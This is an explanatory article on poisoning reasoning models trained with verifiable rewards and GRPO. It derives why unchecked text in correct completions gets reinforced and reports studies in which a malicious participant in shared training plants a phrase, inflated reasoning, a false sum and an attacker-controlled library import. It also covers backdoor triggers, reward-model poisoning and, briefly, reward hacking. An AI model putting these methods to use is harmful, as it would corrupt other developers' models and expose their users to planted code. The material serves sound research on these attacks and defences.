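# Data poisoning of reasoning models through rewards that check only format and final answer

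## How training on checked answers works

Data poisoning is the insertion of material into a model's training so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Reasoning models, the language models that write out their working before they answer, are vulnerable to a form of it that depends on how developers now train them. The model attempts a problem, a short program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Usually the program checks only that the output has the required format and that the final answer is right, so a completion with something planted in its working can still get the highest score.

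This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A verifiable reward is a score computed by a rule or a program, such as an answer match or a unit test, rather than by a person or a learned model. The program that computes it is called the verifier. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits RLVR with the recent progress of reasoning models. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) describe reinforcement learning in general as a standard part of the training that follows a model's initial training on web text. Reinforcement learning is typically the last stage, so whatever it strengthens remains in the finished model.

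### Imitation and reward

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. It helps with mathematics and logic because each token can build on what the model has already written. Researchers first got models to write these chains by prompting them, sometimes just by asking them to go step by step, and later trained models to produce them.

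In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model example responses and raise the probability of each token in them. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, used SFT on school mathematics problems, raising the probability of the tokens in the worked solution and the answer but not those in the question. Because SFT trains a model to imitate its examples, the model picks up the bad habits in them as well as the good ones.

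Reinforcement learning needs no example responses. The model writes its own attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an experimental model called R1-Zero that was trained this way without SFT. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The reward depended on the final answers, "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself". DeepSeek's engineers left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would hold the model back, and they wanted it to be free to find others.

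### One training step, in order

R1-Zero was trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The "policy" is the model being trained. GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses a second network of about the same size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and instead compares several attempts at the same question with each other. The *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's widely used training library, divides a training step into generating completions, computing the advantage, estimating how far the model has drifted from a reference model, and computing the loss.

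Each R1-Zero training step began with 32 questions. Each question was placed in a fixed template with instructions to put the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. Every question has a reference answer, or a set of tests for programming tasks, which the verifier uses but the model does not see.

For each question, the model writes a **group** of completions. A completion is one full output, including both the reasoning and the answer. R1-Zero wrote 16 per question, or 512 per training step, and the DeepSeekMath model wrote 64 per question. The completions differ because the model samples its tokens at random, so some reach the right answer and others don't. A completion is on-policy if the model being trained wrote it and off-policy if it came from anywhere else.

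**The verifier.** Kocyigit and Yildirim printed the code of their reward, which makes a good specimen because nothing about it is unusual. Their study concerns test questions that leak into training data and has no attacker in it. For mathematics, six small functions each award points, and the points add up:

| What the function checks | Points |
|---|---|
| The reasoning tags and answer tags are complete, in order, with nothing outside them | 1 |
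| The text inside the answer tags matches the reference answer | 2 |
| The text inside the answer tags is a whole number | 0.5 |
| The tags stand on lines of their own | 0.5 |
| The tags are in order, under a looser pattern | 0.5 |
| Individual tags are used correctly | a fraction |

The second row checks the answer. Most of the rest checks the format, and an answer of the right type gets half a point, so a wrong whole number in correctly formatted tags still receives some reward. None of the six functions evaluates the content of the reasoning. The format patterns check that the tags are present and accept any text between them. A completion that carefully derives 42 therefore gets the same score as one that fills the same space with nonsense and then states 42.

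For programming tasks, Kocyigit and Yildirim ran the model's code against tests. They gave it two points multiplied by the share of tests passed, plus up to 0.25 points for type annotations and up to 0.25 for brevity. This reward, too, checks only part of the output, since a program can pass every test and also do something the tests don't cover.

Other developers use simpler versions. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) describes a common one that gives the full reward if format and answer both pass and nothing otherwise. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report that introduced the name RLVR, gave 10 points for a correct completion and 0 for any other. *DeepSeek-R1* added an accuracy score and a format score with equal weight. The format score tends to stop mattering early in training, because once every completion has its tags in place, only the answer affects which completions score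 higher. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the format reward in one replication project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, reached its maximum within about 60 steps.

**The advantage.** GRPO next turns each reward into a comparison with the rest of the group. If the group has $G$ completions with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of completion $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

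where mean is the group's average reward and std its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Take a reward of 1 for passing both checks and 0 for failing either, and suppose 4 of 16 completions pass. The mean is 0.25. Each of the four gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each of the other twelve about −0.6. If only one of the sixteen passes, its advantage is nearly 4, so a rare success pulls much harder on the model than a common one. If all sixteen pass, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the question pushes the model in no direction.

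**The update.** Finally the algorithm changes the model's parameters so that completions with positive advantage become more likely and those with negative advantage less so. Blagoev and colleagues give a simplified formula for the case of one update per batch of completions. Written as a quantity that training increases, it is

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|a_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a_i|}\frac{\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid p\circ a_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{detach}}}(a_{i,t}\mid p\circ a_{i,<t})}\,A_i \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

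The symbols stand for the following:

- $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $p$ the prompt, $a_i$ the $i$-th completion and $|a_i|$ its length in tokens.
- $a_{i,t}$ is token number $t$ of that completion, $a_{i,<t}$ everything before it, and $\circ$ joins two pieces of text.
- $\pi_\theta(\dots)$ is the probability the model gives to that token after the prompt and the earlier tokens.
- $\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{detach}}}$ is the same probability, which the algorithm treats as a fixed number.
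- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. $\beta$ sets how much that distance costs.

The fraction always equals 1 because its top and bottom are equal, but training uses its slope. Raising $J$ means raising the probability of every token in completions with positive advantage and lowering it in completions with negative advantage. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) write the same idea more briefly as a loss that training reduces, equal to minus the average of each completion's log-probability times its advantage.

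Developers who make several updates from one batch need a longer formula, because after the first update the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the completions. The formula divides the current model's probability by the older model's, and a clipping rule limits how much this ratio can contribute. The divergence term is optional in practice. DeepSeek kept it for R1-Zero with a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps. Blagoev and colleagues leave it out, as several other groups had done.

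*DeepSeekMath* explains that when the reward judges only the outcome, every token in a completion receives the same advantage, which is why $A_i$ has no index $t$. This matters for poisoning because training makes text that no check covers more or less likely along with the rest of the completion. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a variant that scores each reasoning step separately, but this needs a learned scoring model.

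### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts any interference by an adversary with a model during training as a poisoning attack. In data poisoning, the adversary controls part of the training data. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, which may be a single odd word or a whole instruction. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so a developer who tests it on ordinary inputs can easily miss the backdoor. Some poisoning uses no trigger and aims to make the behaviour appear whatever the input.

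The usual measure is the attack success rate, roughly the share of test outputs that show the planted behaviour, but studies define it differently. Guo and colleagues count harmful answers to prompts that carry the trigger. Blagoev and colleagues count planted content in the outputs of honest participants' models, with no trigger involved, and for one attack they report output length as the success rate. Lai and colleagues measure how often the model calls a server that the attacker runs. The same rate may therefore describe quite different things in different studies.

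Planting a backdoor can take very little data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger. 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, though 100 were not. For the largest model, they made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

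Souly and colleagues studied poisoning in pretraining and SFT, where the attacker writes text that the model learns to imitate. Reinforcement learning is harder to poison this way because the model normally writes its own training text. The attacker has to influence training through something else, which before RLVR was the reward.

### The learned reward model as an earlier way in

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, bases its reward on people's preferences and has four stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on conversations. Annotators then compare pairs of its responses and mark the better one. The developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a person would prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

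Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator on a public dataset of preferences about harmlessness. In some of the comparisons, they added a secret word to the prompt and swapped the labels, so that the more harmful response was marked as preferred. Poisoning 0.5% of the data reduced the reward model's accuracy at ranking the safe response above the harmful one from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. Poisoning 4% reduced it to about 30%. On prompts without the word, accuracy held up even when 10% of the data was poisoned, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

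Getting the backdoor from the reward model into the finished chatbot was much harder. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, an attacker had to poison about 5% of the annotations, and that figure assumes that the developers use the same prompts for training the reward model and for reinforcement learning. Rando and Tramèr give as one reason that a dishonest annotator can mislabel only the responses they are shown, while during reinforcement learning the model generates new responses and the reward model scores them.

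Replacing the reward model with a rule should prevent attackers from corrupting it through flipped preference labels, because a rule does not learn from labels. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) called rule-based validation "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". For *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's engineers avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* likewise holds that a simple accuracy reward leaves "little room for unintended optimization", but grants that rules can fail in corner cases. These sources are mainly concerned with a model gaming its own reward, rather than with attackers. Blagoev and colleagues explicitly address attackers, writing that reward-model poisoning does not apply to GRPO because GRPO uses verifiable rewards.

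Any protection this training offers comes from the rule-based reward rather than from GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* first ran GRPO with a trained reward model, and *Tulu 3* trained on verifiable rewards with PPO. The protection also covers only the part of training that the rule scores. The final reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 used learned reward models again for helpfulness and safety, and the safety model, trained on 106,000 labelled prompts, assessed the reasoning as well as the answer.

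Guo and colleagues go further and argue that rule-based rewards make RLVR easier to manipulate. On the narrow point the engineers' expectation holds: nobody can poison preference labels that do not exist. But the verifier is one component among several, and an attacker who leaves it alone can still tamper with what goes into it. Without a learned reward model, these points of entry remain:

| Point of entry | What the attacker changes | What can stay clean |
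|---|---|---|
| Completions | Some of the outputs in a group, when several parties generate and share them | Questions, verifier, starting model |
| Questions | Some of the training prompts and their reference answers | Verifier, training algorithm, starting model |
| Model before reinforcement learning | Pretraining data, SFT data or the saved model itself | Questions, verifier, training algorithm |
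| Verifier | The rule that turns a completion into a reward | Questions, starting model |

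## Why a reward can strengthen behaviour it never checks

However an attacker introduces the poison, it reaches the model through the single advantage that all tokens in a completion share. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training methods assign credit, puts DeepSeek-R1's average output on a 2025 mathematics competition at about 23,000 tokens, of which only a few state the answer.

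Many of the steps in a model's reasoning may have little to do with getting the answer right. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split models' reasoning into steps and measured how much each one raised the probability of the correct answer. Most raised it little or not at all, and only 4% scored a gain above 0.5 on their measure. A step with a small gain may still prepare for a later one, so this doesn't prove that the low-scoring steps were useless.

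A feature of correct completions doesn't necessarily become more common. A verbal tic that appears in correct completions usually appears in wrong ones too, where the advantage is negative. Whether the tic becomes more common depends on the balance between the positive and negative advantages, which can be calculated exactly in a simple case.

### The push on a habit

Consider a habit $h$ that can start only at one particular token position, such as a stock phrase that the model sometimes writes straight after the opening reasoning tag. The model computes its token probabilities from scores called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. Raising one token's logit by 0.7 while the others stay fixed roughly doubles that token's odds. Whether a training step strengthens the habit therefore depends on how it changes the logit of the phrase's first token relative to the others.

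Let $\pi$ be the probability the model gives that token, and let $h_i$ be 1 if completion $i$ starts the habit and 0 if it doesn't. *STARE* (2026), a paper on keeping a model's outputs varied during training, derives the effect of a single sampled token on the logits. For the phrase's first token, completion $i$ contributes

$$A_i\,(h_i - \pi)$$

per unit of step size. A successful completion with the habit raises the logit. A successful completion without it lowers the logit slightly, because the token it used instead gains at the phrase's expense. Negative advantages reverse both effects. Adding up the group gives

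$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,(h_i-\pi) \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i h_i \;-\; \pi\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i h_i$$

The term with $\pi$ disappears because advantages measure distance from the group's mean and therefore sum to zero. What remains is the sum of the advantages of the completions that have the habit. Writing $\bar r$ for the mean reward and $\sigma$ for its standard deviation, the definition of the advantage turns this into

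$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} h_i\,\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma} \;=\; \frac{G\,\mathrm{Cov}(h,r)}{\sigma}$$

The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(h,r)$, is the group average of $(h_i-\bar h)(r_i-\bar r)$. It is positive if the habit and the reward tend to occur together, negative if they tend to occur apart, and zero if they have no linear relation. The formula does not depend on whether the verifier examined the habit.

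*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) proves a more general result. When rewards are simply right or wrong and a share $p$ of completions are right, GRPO's objective equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times the gap between the average scores of right and wrong completions. A completion's score reflects how much more likely the model has become to write it. The push on the habit per completion is therefore $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times the habit's frequency in right completions minus its frequency in wrong ones.

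The derivation assumes that every completion reaches the choice in the same context, which is true of the first word after the reasoning tag but rarely of a phrase in mid-solution. It also assumes that all completions have the same length, because GRPO's division by length would otherwise give each token of a longer completion less weight. It assumes one update per batch, with no clipping or divergence penalty, and omits the constant factor 1/(group size × length), which scales every push equally.

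It also assumes plain gradient steps, whereas developers use optimisers that rescale them. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared a related covariance formula, for the variety of a model's outputs, with real training runs and found only weak correlations. The paper suggests that this difference in optimisers may explain the result. The sign of the push and the comparison between groups are therefore more dependable than the push's exact size.

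### Four groups of twelve

The four groups below are invented illustrations, each with 12 completions and a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

| Group | With the habit | Without the habit | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Push on the habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 3, all right | 9, of which 6 right | +0.577 | −1.732 | 1.73 |
| (b) | 3, all right | 9, all wrong | +1.732 | −0.577 | 5.20 |
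| (c) | 3, all right | 9, all right | 0 | none wrong | 0 |
| (d) | 4, of which 3 right | 8, of which 6 right | +0.577 | −1.732 | 0 |

In group (a), nine completions are right, so the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right completion gets an advantage of 0.577. Three of them have the habit, and their advantages add up to 1.73. The other six lack it, but their advantages are outweighed by those of the three failures, which get −1.732 each. Training strengthens the habit because all three failures also lack it.

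Group (b) could contain the same three completions, word for word, and the push would still be three times as strong, because the other nine now fail. This makes a right answer rarer and its advantage larger. In group (c) every completion succeeds, so every advantage is zero and the habit doesn't change. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum for Reasoning*, note that such groups become more frequent during training as the model masters the easier questions.

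The habit in group (d) is harmless, since the success rate is 75% with or without it. Three of the four completions with the habit are right and together contribute +1.73, and the fourth is wrong and contributes −1.73, so the contributions cancel. The verifier does not check for the habit in either (a) or (d), and it passes nine completions in both. An unchecked behaviour therefore becomes more common only if it is correlated with reward, and it becomes rarer if it is correlated with failure.

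GRPO compares completions only with others for the same question. A habit is therefore not reinforced just because it is common on easy questions and rare on hard ones.

Chance alone can produce a push as large as the one in (a). If three of the twelve completions carry the habit at random and nine are right, all three will be right 38% of the time, and the push will have a standard deviation of about 1.6. Over 100 such groups, these random pushes mostly cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of about 16. A steady push of 1.73 adds up to 173 over the same number of groups, ignoring changes in the model along the way. So an attacker who wants to plant a habit reliably needs a link between the habit and the reward that recurs from group to group.

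A model can change even when the average push from the reward is zero. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the verifier with a fair coin toss, which on average has no covariance with anything in a completion. Starting from one checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model with 13.5% accuracy on synthetic arithmetic, 500 steps of this training raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 percentage points. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The average change was smaller at other checkpoints from the same stage of training, and at one of them accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points.

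Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is the clipping rule, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the bias it can cause. If a token's probability can rise by at most 20%, a token at 0.5 can climb to 0.6 but a token at 0.001 only to 0.0012, so clipping may favour what the model already does. That paper argues that the bias doesn't explain the gains, and relates them to how accurate the model already is. Mao and colleagues find this second explanation incomplete too. They trained two checkpoints on identical completions with identical random rewards, and the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average while the earlier one gained 2.9. These experiments measured accuracy, not planted habits, but they show that the starting model affects the outcome in ways the covariance formula leaves out.

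### How a habit comes to go with reward

When a model trains only on its own completions, two obstacles can keep a habit from being strengthened. First, the model must already produce the habit at least occasionally. If no completion in the group has it, every $h_i$ is zero and so is the push. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* that on-policy training amplifies the reasoning skills a model already has and seldom adds new ones. Second, an irrelevant habit will on average land in groups like (d).

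Training can strengthen a habit the model already has if the habit accompanies success, even if it doesn't cause it. For example, if the model uses a certain phrase mainly when it recognises a problem and picks a method that works, on-policy training can amplify the phrase along with the method. An attacker can exploit this by planting a behaviour before reinforcement learning starts. Lai and colleagues, for instance, saw clean training amplify a planted tool call.

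Off-policy completions remove both obstacles. An attacker who can submit completions takes a correct solution, adds the phrase and sends it in. The habit no longer has to come from the model, and every completion that carries it is right because the attacker selected it for being right. If a fraction $f$ of the group carries the habit and the remaining completions succeed at a rate $p_0$, the covariance is

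$$\mathrm{Cov}(h,r) = f\,(1-f)\,(1-p_0)$$

This is positive in every mixed group until all the other completions succeed. The phrase contributes nothing to the answer, so the link comes entirely from the attacker's choice of what to submit. In groups (a), (b) and (c), $p_0$ is two thirds, zero and one, respectively.

Blagoev and colleagues, whose attacks on shared training work this way, calculated that if all the other completions fail, the poison has the most effect when it makes up about half the group and is still fairly strong at one fifth. They also calculated that the effect weakens as the honest completions improve. The covariance formula is consistent with the first result. In a group of 12, the push peaks at 6.0 when half the group is poisoned and is 4.8 when one fifth is.

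Honest developers create the same link on purpose. Yan and colleagues collected worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and kept 45,000 after discarding those that had wrong answers or were too long. They then grouped one of these solutions with seven attempts by the model being trained. Their version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the imported solution gets an advantage of 0.875 if all seven attempts fail, 0.375 if four succeed and 0 if all seven succeed. The model therefore imitates DeepSeek-R1 mostly on problems it can't solve itself. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the method's average score was 6.4 points higher than that of earlier RLVR methods.

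Other systems import solutions for the same reason. *MAG* (2026), which trains agents to operate websites, adds cached expert runs to groups of the model's own attempts to supply successes the model cannot yet produce. *RePO* (2026) has the model rewrite an outside solution in its own style and inserts the result only when most of the group's attempts have failed. Both methods add outside text when right answers are scarce, which is when a right answer receives the largest advantage, and everything else in the text receives that advantage too. Rewriting might remove an odd phrase, but it could easily preserve a faulty step or an unnecessary tool call.

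Importance weighting, a standard correction for off-policy text, would weaken the effect. It multiplies the push on a token's logit by the model's probability for that token divided by the source's probability for it. If the attacker always writes the phrase and the model would start it one time in a thousand, each poisoned completion pushes the logit of the phrase's first token at a thousandth of full strength.

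The same correction also holds back useful steps that the model would rarely take. Yan and colleagues found that their model learned mostly from imported tokens to which it already gave a high probability, and little from unfamiliar ones. They changed the weighting to make the update for a one-in-a-thousand token about ten times larger. *MAG* has no access to its expert's probabilities and uses the trained model's instead, so the expert's tokens start out with full weight. In shared training, as Blagoev and colleagues describe it, the algorithm implicitly treats the completions it receives as the model's own, so an improbable phrase again gets nearly the full update.

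### Credit for steps and tokens

The more direct remedy would be to stop giving every token the same advantage. Zhang defines the credit of a token or step as the expected difference in reward when something else takes its place, with the same state before it and the same model and verifier after it. By this definition an irrelevant phrase earns nothing. In group (b), swapping the phrase for an ordinary opening and letting the model carry on would leave its chance of success unchanged. If $c_i$ is the credit at the choice in completion $i$, the push becomes

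$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} c_i\,(h_i-\pi)$$

With every $c_i$ at zero, the habit stops growing even though each completion that carries it is right.

Measuring credit this way takes a lot of computation. One method in Zhang's survey, VinePPO, estimates the chance of success from a given point by having the model finish the solution several times. Doing this four times at every token of a 23,000-token chain would require 92,000 extra continuations for one completion. Another method, SCAR, divides the reward among segments by Shapley values, a rule from game theory under which a segment that never contributes receives exactly zero. The exact calculation requires $2^n$ combinations for $n$ segments, or about a million for 20 segments, so SCAR samples some of them. SPRO removes one step at a time and measures how far the chance of a correct answer drops.

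Methods that need less compute use a process reward model, a second model trained to score reasoning steps. This reintroduces a learned judge, which an attacker could corrupt. Zhang classifies such judges as proxies unless researchers have calibrated them against real interventions.

Another difficulty is that many current methods add the finer scores to the old advantage instead of replacing it. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) distribute a process reward model's score for a step over tokens according to their influence on that score. They then add each token's reward to the usual advantage for the whole completion. A token in a well-scored step receives at least the full score of the step, and influential tokens receive extra. This method would therefore reinforce a planted phrase in such a step more strongly than ordinary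 GRPO would.

Li and colleagues also keep the whole-completion advantage on every token. For correct completions, they add a term that rewards steps for raising the probability of the right answer. If the completion is too long, the term also penalises the steps that raise this probability least. Each token receives the scores of all the steps that end after it, so a phrase at the start shares the credit for the whole solution.

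To cancel the push on a rare habit in the worked groups, an added term would have to give each of the three completions in group (a) an extra credit of about −0.577 at the phrase's first token, and about −1.73 in group (b). A score of zero is correct for an irrelevant phrase, but it cancels none of the push while the old advantage stays in place. Both methods aim at accuracy or brevity, and they achieve it. Li and colleagues shortened a small model's reasoning by 56.3% while its accuracy rose. Neither paper tests its method against poisoning.

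Denser rewards can create a learning signal in groups like (c), where the right-or-wrong reward gives none. Chen and colleagues add a reward for how strongly the reasoning raises the probability of the model's answer. Their measure varied within the group in more than 95% of the cases where the right-or-wrong reward did not. The relevant covariance is then with the combined reward, so a habit that correlates with the new term can grow even when every answer is correct.

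Blagoev and colleagues doubt that scoring each step would stop their attacks, because step scores are based on particular features of a solution, not on every word. They consider an accurate reward for each token the ideal defence, since the model could then learn from a poisoned solution without learning the poison. But they think this is impractical, because judging each token would require a model that already performs the task well.

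Perfect credit assignment would keep training from strengthening habits that contribute nothing to the reward. But an unwanted behaviour that makes a passing score more likely, such as calling an untrustworthy tool that returns correct answers, would still receive positive credit, so training would strengthen it.

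## Poisoned completions in shared training

An attacker who can write some of the completions can insert a habit directly, without waiting for the model to produce it. Blagoev and colleagues tested this in decentralised GRPO, in which machines with different owners answer questions, share their completions and train on the combined pool. Using one malicious machine out of four, they taught the other three to include an album title when solving mathematics problems, reason at unnecessary length, get a simple sum wrong and import an external code library.

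### How machines share completions

Generating completions takes most of the computation in this kind of training. Templar Research's *grail-v0*, an operator's account of one shared network, cites a ratio of about four to one between generation and model updates. Generation is also easy to divide among machines, because each can write its completions without waiting for the others and then send only text. Participants in federated learning, an older form of shared training, exchange numerical updates to the model, which take far more bandwidth.

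*Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Gensyn, which tested it on thousands of volunteers' computers. Each machine trains its own model and broadcasts questions, reference answers and completions to the others as plain text. The other machines sample from what they receive, score the samples with their own verifiers and train on them. A receiving machine treats this text as if its own model had written it, "regardless of how unlikely" that is.

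In a controlled test with eight models of half a billion parameters each, the total reward was 94% higher when half of the training material came from other machines than when every machine trained alone. When three quarters came from other machines, the gain fell to 68% and training became less steady.

Formatting also spread between the machines. Amico and colleagues at first rewarded correct formatting separately, then dropped that reward because the right format spread through the whole network almost immediately without it. The format still affected the score indirectly, since the verifier had to be able to find the answer. Blagoev and colleagues later tested text that did not affect the score.

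In federated learning, participants can guard against poisoning by comparing numerical updates and rejecting or trimming the outliers. Blagoev and colleagues point out that these methods don't apply directly when the machines exchange text, as they do here.

Shared training comes in two forms. In **vertical** training, each machine chooses its own questions and writes the whole group of completions for each one. In **horizontal** training, all the machines answer the same questions, and each writes part of every group. With four machines, 32 questions per round and 12 completions per question, each machine writes 96 completions in either form. In vertical training it writes 12 completions for each of 8 questions, and in horizontal training it writes 3 for each of 32. Vertical training doesn't require the machines to coordinate which questions they use, while horizontal training gives each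 question a more varied group of completions.

An attacker has more control in vertical training, where a malicious machine picks the questions and determines which completions in its groups will be right or wrong. In horizontal training, its three completions are compared with nine from other machines.

### The experiments

Blagoev and colleagues used these numbers in a study published in July 2026 in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference. For mathematics, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter base model of Qwen2.5, an open model family, on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. For programming, they trained the Qwen2.5 coding model of the same size on OpenMathInstruct, where the model solves mathematics problems by writing Python. Three machines were honest and one was malicious. Each experiment ran for 100 iterations, each with one round of generation followed by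 one update. The results are averages over five runs with different random seeds.

Each completion received a reward of 1 or 0. In mathematics, a completion scored 1 if the correct answer appeared inside the answer tags, even with other words around it, so "54 cows" passed when the answer was 54. In programming, the verifier ran the code and compared its output with the correct answer. The attacker knew the reward rules, the reference answers and a full worked solution to each question. Such solutions are easy to get because GSM8K and most other common datasets include them.

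The results below refer to the honest machines' completions.

| Planted behaviour | Task | Form of training | Result on the honest machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase "Hail to the Thief" at the start of the reasoning | GSM8K | Horizontal | In almost 100% of completions within 40 iterations |
| Needlessly long reasoning | GSM8K | Vertical | Length more than doubled |
| A false sum: 2 and 2 make 5 | GSM8K | Vertical | About 90% |
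| Import and use of the attacker's code library | OpenMathInstruct | Horizontal | Over 50% |

Blagoev and colleagues chose the title of a Radiohead album as a harmless and improbable stand-in for something malicious. One completion from an honest machine begins "All hail to the thief, The cost to buy two laptops is" and then solves the problem correctly. Two laptops cost $1,200 and four smartphones $1,600, so a customer who pays $3,000 gets $200 back. The answer tags contain 200, and the completion earns the full reward.

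In the first 15 iterations or so, the honest models often wrote phrases that differed from the intended one by a word or two. This fits an update that raises the probability of each token separately. The phrase also did not have to be plausible or stay at the start. In a further test, the attacker put a nonsense phrase into every sentence of the solution, and Blagoev and colleagues conclude that practically any insertion is possible.

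Once every completion in a group contains the phrase, its presence has zero covariance with the reward, so training stops strengthening it. The reward does not penalize the phrase, so it would probably persist after the attacker left, but the experiments did not test this.

**Long reasoning.** In this attack, the malicious machine sampled many completions from the model under training and submitted the longest correct ones unedited. The honest models' completions more than doubled in length, even though GRPO's division by length gives each token of a long completion less weight. Anyone who deployed such a model would pay for the extra tokens.

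These runs limited the question and completion together to 1,024 tokens. Raising the limit to 1,280 and 1,536 did not make the completions much longer. The attack worked considerably better in horizontal training than in vertical training.

The attacker rewrote correct programs to import basic arithmetic functions from a library the attacker might own. The library calculates correctly, so the programs print the right answer and pass the check. Its owner could add harmful code once the trained model was in use.

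This was the least successful of the four attacks, partly because of how Blagoev and colleagues counted successes. Honest models often imported the library but solved the problem without it, and sometimes they tried to import a function that it didn't contain. Neither counted as a success. But Python runs a library's code as soon as a program imports it, so either case would probably be enough for an attacker who wants to run code on someone else's computer, and the reported rate is too low by that standard.

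However, a poisoned program earns its reward only if the attacker's library is available wherever the honest machines run the code. A verifier that allowed only approved libraries would give the program zero. The honest models' rewards fell noticeably during the library attack and slightly during the phrase attack. Blagoev and colleagues do not know why. Failed imports may account for part of the drop in the programming runs.

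### The false sum and the answer check

A false sum should be harder to plant than a phrase, because it can make the final answer wrong. The attacker avoids this by writing the false result and then continuing with the true one. In one poisoned solution about groceries, two cartons at $2 each come to $5, but the next line adds $4 for them and the total is correct. The verifier checks only the total, so it gives the full reward.

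The honest models learned the false sum 2 + 2 = 5 but did not learn to ignore it when calculating. In one completion, a model counts two people taking two rides each as five rides. It multiplies 5 by 6 tickets, adds the resulting 30 to its total and answers 66 tickets instead of 60. The honest models' accuracy on held-out questions that require adding or multiplying 2 and 2 fell substantially as the attack took effect.

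The behaviour reached about 90% even though the answer check penalises it, partly because the attacker can choose its questions. Only vertical training allows this choice, so Blagoev and colleagues ran the attack only in that form. In every iteration, the malicious machine can fill all 8 of its groups with questions that need the sum. The honest machines draw their 24 questions without this preference, so only occasional questions need it.

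The covariance formula roughly describes the balance within groups, though it is less exact for a choice made partway through a solution. If the attacker submits six poisoned solutions that pass and six completions that fail, the push towards the false sum is 6. In an honest group where eleven completions make the mistake and fail and one gets everything right, the push is −3.3. If all twelve fail, every advantage is zero and training on the group does nothing to correct the mistake. This would happen in 28% of the honest groups that involve the sum if each completion independently had a 90% chance of making the mistake.

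The correction also has a weakness. The verifier gives the same reward to a model that drops the false sum and to one that writes it but calculates with the right number, as the attacker's solutions do. The reward therefore does not discourage the second behavior, although the fall in accuracy shows that the honest models had not generally learned it within 100 iterations.

Blagoev and colleagues attribute the plateau at 90% to their definition of success, which counted only a result of 5. Completions in which 2 times 2 equaled 6, or 2 plus 2 equaled 3, therefore counted as failures. An attacker who merely wants a model that calculates badly would count them as successes. The models had apparently learned to make an error at this point before they learned which error to make.

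### How much control the attacker needs

Blagoev and colleagues varied the malicious share of the completions. The phrase attack in horizontal training failed when that share was very low, while the false sum in vertical training lost little of its success as the share fell. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments planted different behaviours, but the difference is to be expected. Reducing the attacker's share leaves it with a smaller part of every group in horizontal training, whereas in vertical training it has fewer groups but still controls all of each one.

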